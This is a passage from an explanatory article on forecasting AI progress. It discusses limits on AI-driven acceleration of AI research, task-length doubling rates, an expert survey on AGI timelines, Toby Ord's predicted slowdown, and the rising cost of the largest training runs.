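An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training has two necessary stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls only by about half, because the other stage hasn't changed. Some improvements are also limited. Code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, for example, can only get twice as fast. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and report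 a common view that agents so far reach only the low-hanging fruit. The AI might also become excellent at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without getting much better at work that is harder to check.

Two of the paper's economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, described its calculation as "very loose" in a July 2026 note for METR. They listed shortages of data, compute and experiments that might end an acceleration, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. The calculation also leaves out the revenue from more capable AI, which pays for more chips. That feedback can speed up progress even if the software feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

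### Current forecasts and the growth of compute

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, includes compute directly in the model it published in December 2025. The model combines computing for experiments with human and automated programmers, so a shortage of chips slows research even when programmers are plentiful. According to Alexander, the group guessed that AI would begin to seriously speed up its own development once it could do tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months. In April 2026 the group estimated that the length of task AI can do was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, going from tasks of one working day to tasks of three weeks (about four doublings) or three months (about six) would take roughly 16 to 27 months. This assumes that whatever drives the trend, including growth in compute, continues.

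The Forecasting Research Institute asks people for their judgement instead of building a model. In April and May 2026 it surveyed a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050, and the median among forecasters with strong track records was 2047. The expert date matches Cotra's original one, but that doesn't support her method, since respondents may have made different assumptions about compute. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

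The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027 because developers are using up gains they can make only once. One of these came from reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good answers. When that stage took 1 per cent of training compute, a developer could make it ten times larger and raise the total by only 9 per cent. Once it takes half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord's forecast therefore depends on compute being expensive, but it also implies that current training methods are inefficient at turning extra compute into ability, and a better method could change that.

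Spending on the largest runs can't keep growing at its present rate for long either. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Each dollar buys perhaps 1.4 times as much computing every year, so the cost of the largest run must roughly triple annually to sustain that growth. If the largest run cost $1 billion in 2026, the largest in 2031 would cost about $240 billion, close to Cotra's ceiling of 1 per cent of American GDP. After that, compute could grow only about as fast as falling chip prices and economic growth allowed, unless AI had already made the economy grow much faster.
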